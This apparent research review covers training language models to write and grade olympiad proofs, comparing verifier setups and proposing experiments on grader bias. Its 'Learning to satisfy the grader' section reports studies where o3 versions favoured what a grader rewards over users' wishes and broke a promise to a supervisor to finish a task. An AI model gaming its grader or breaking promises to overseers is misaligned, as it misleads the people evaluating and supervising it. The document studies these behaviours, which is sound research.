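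The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the quality, so the improvement may partly reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly. The check also mainly addresses false criticism. When the verifier misses a flaw and lists nothing, the meta-verifier has no criticism to examine, and only the expert's score can reveal the mistake.

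The proof writer also had to grade its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the accuracy and quality of its self-assessment. A writer that produced a worthless proof could therefore earn 0.24 by explaining why it was worthless, but would earn nothing if it called the proof perfect.

As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof was labelled correct. This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But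 a proof whose flaws the verifier never finds is labelled correct, and that label trains the next verifier to accept the same flaws.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's grades. The model needed a great deal of computation to produce them. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The experiments show that this kind of training can work, but they don't include a version of the model trained only on final answers, so they don't show how much of the success came from rewarding the reasoning.

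### Newer proof-writing models

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* adapts this method to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The reinforcement learning used 9,597 problems that the model solved in one to three of four attempts. This training kept the reward for the proof but dropped the one for self-assessment. Another version of the model was trained on 414,890 worked examples of writing, revising and checking proofs.

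A jury of three other LLMs graded the models' proofs on 30 development problems worth 210 points in total. The original model scored 162, the version trained on examples 165, and the version trained by reinforcement learning 180. Each model wrote, checked and revised its own proofs, so better checking could explain some of the gain.

The same jury labeled the 300 mostly difficult proofs used to test these models as verifiers. A single model accepted a proof only if it gave full marks in all eight of its judgments.

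| Verifier | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| After training on examples | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained models, all 16 judgments | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained models, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Much of the change seems to come from the trained models becoming stricter rather than more skilled. When they needed only 12 of 16 favourable judgments to accept a proof, both models had error rates close to the original model's. Strictness is still useful in a search for proofs, because wrongly accepting a proof ends the search, while a wrongly rejected proof can still be revised.

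Requiring unanimity doesn't catch a flaw that every verifier misses. One accepted proof relied on a false claim of symmetry, and a counterexample disproves its result, yet all three models gave it full marks in all eight of their judgments. At the 2026 Olympiad, the system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold, while its own verifier and the outside jury estimated about 32. The whole difference came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* attributes the difference to a blind spot shared by the model graders.

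*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also trains a verifier with rewards from a meta-verifier, and accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all pass. The combined method reached an F1 score of 82.1 on proofs held out from training, substantially better than GPT-5.5, but this score doesn't isolate the effect of the meta-verifier.

Training with a much weaker grader can also produce a useful model. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 olympiad-style problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and GPT-oss-20B graded the model's proofs from 0 to 7. Scores on two proof benchmarks rose during reinforcement learning. The final model scored 40% on one of them, IMO-ProofBench, and 57% when it could use up to two million tokens per problem.

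GPT-oss-20B has trouble with missing steps, but the marking schemes probably helped it here because they list the required steps. The result also fits the arithmetic above, in which a grader only has to favour sound proofs on average. But the trained model first learned from 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, so GPT-oss-20B's rewards explain only part of the result.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

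A model could exploit a grader's blind spots by accident, because training reinforces whatever scores well. It could also learn to work out what the grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for the second tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training.

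They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style the grader rewards in its documents, the copies' behaviour depends on what they have learned about the grader.

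Later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones, averaged over 14 coding tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and EU law, the effect changed little during training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the trend was clear on two of its four main tests and mixed on the other two.

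In another experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then complete a coding task that required it. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time after seeing documents that described a grader rewarding completion, compared with 9% after seeing documents that described a grader rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so nearly all of the change came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty.

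This experiment measured coding style and honesty, not the soundness of solutions, and no grader overlooked a bad argument, so it doesn't test fallacy oversight. But the results make it more plausible that a model might deliberately skip steps if it has learned that its grader doesn't penalize this. None of these studies tested that.

### Does outcome training make graders biased?

Outcome rewards might also affect how a model grades, since a model trained to find right answers could focus on them when it judges someone else's work. Sun and colleagues interpret the VAIR results this way, but say they did not investigate the effect of training objectives. Shao and colleagues observe that models trained on final answers often accept invalid proofs. Neither observation shows that the training is the cause, because the models might have graded the same way before that training.

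The indirect evidence is mixed. Process reward models also did poorly on VAIR, but their training labels often depend on final answers too. Nemotron became a much stricter verifier after reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for the proofs it wrote. This suggests that how a model learns to solve problems can change how it grades. But the comparison did not include a version trained on final answers, and the trained verifiers' scores had helped determine which proofs were in the test.

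A direct experiment would train several copies of one open model. One group would be trained with outcome rewards, and another with rewards that also require every step to be valid. Both would see the same problems for the same number of training steps, and neither group would be trained to grade. The problems should come from a field where a program can check each step, such as symbolic logic, because an LLM judge could bring its own biases to the rewards. Each kind of training would need several runs, because results can vary by chance.

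The researchers would then have the original model and every copy grade four versions of each new solution, combining sound or flawed reasoning with a right or wrong answer. Independent experts would first confirm the flaws. The researchers would mainly measure how much more often a grader accepts a flawed solution when its answer is right than when it is wrong. If outcome training causes the bias, this difference should grow during outcome training, and grow less or not at all when the reward also covers the steps. A wrong answer is a legitimate reason to reject a solution, so graders should mark the reasoning separately and name the faulty step.

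The experiment would also need to measure each copy's false rejection rate and how well it solves the problems itself. A model may catch more flaws only by becoming stricter, and a grader that can't find the answer has nothing to compare a solution's answer with. Comparing copies that solve the problems about equally well would help separate a bias towards right answers from the ability to recognise them.

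Researchers could first run a test that needs no new training, using VAIR on Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, the two models that Wen and colleagues compared. The original model may follow grading instructions poorly, so a difference between the two wouldn't prove that outcome rewards cause the bias. But if both models accepted solutions with the same flaws equally often, and rejected sound solutions equally often, the training explanation would look much weaker.
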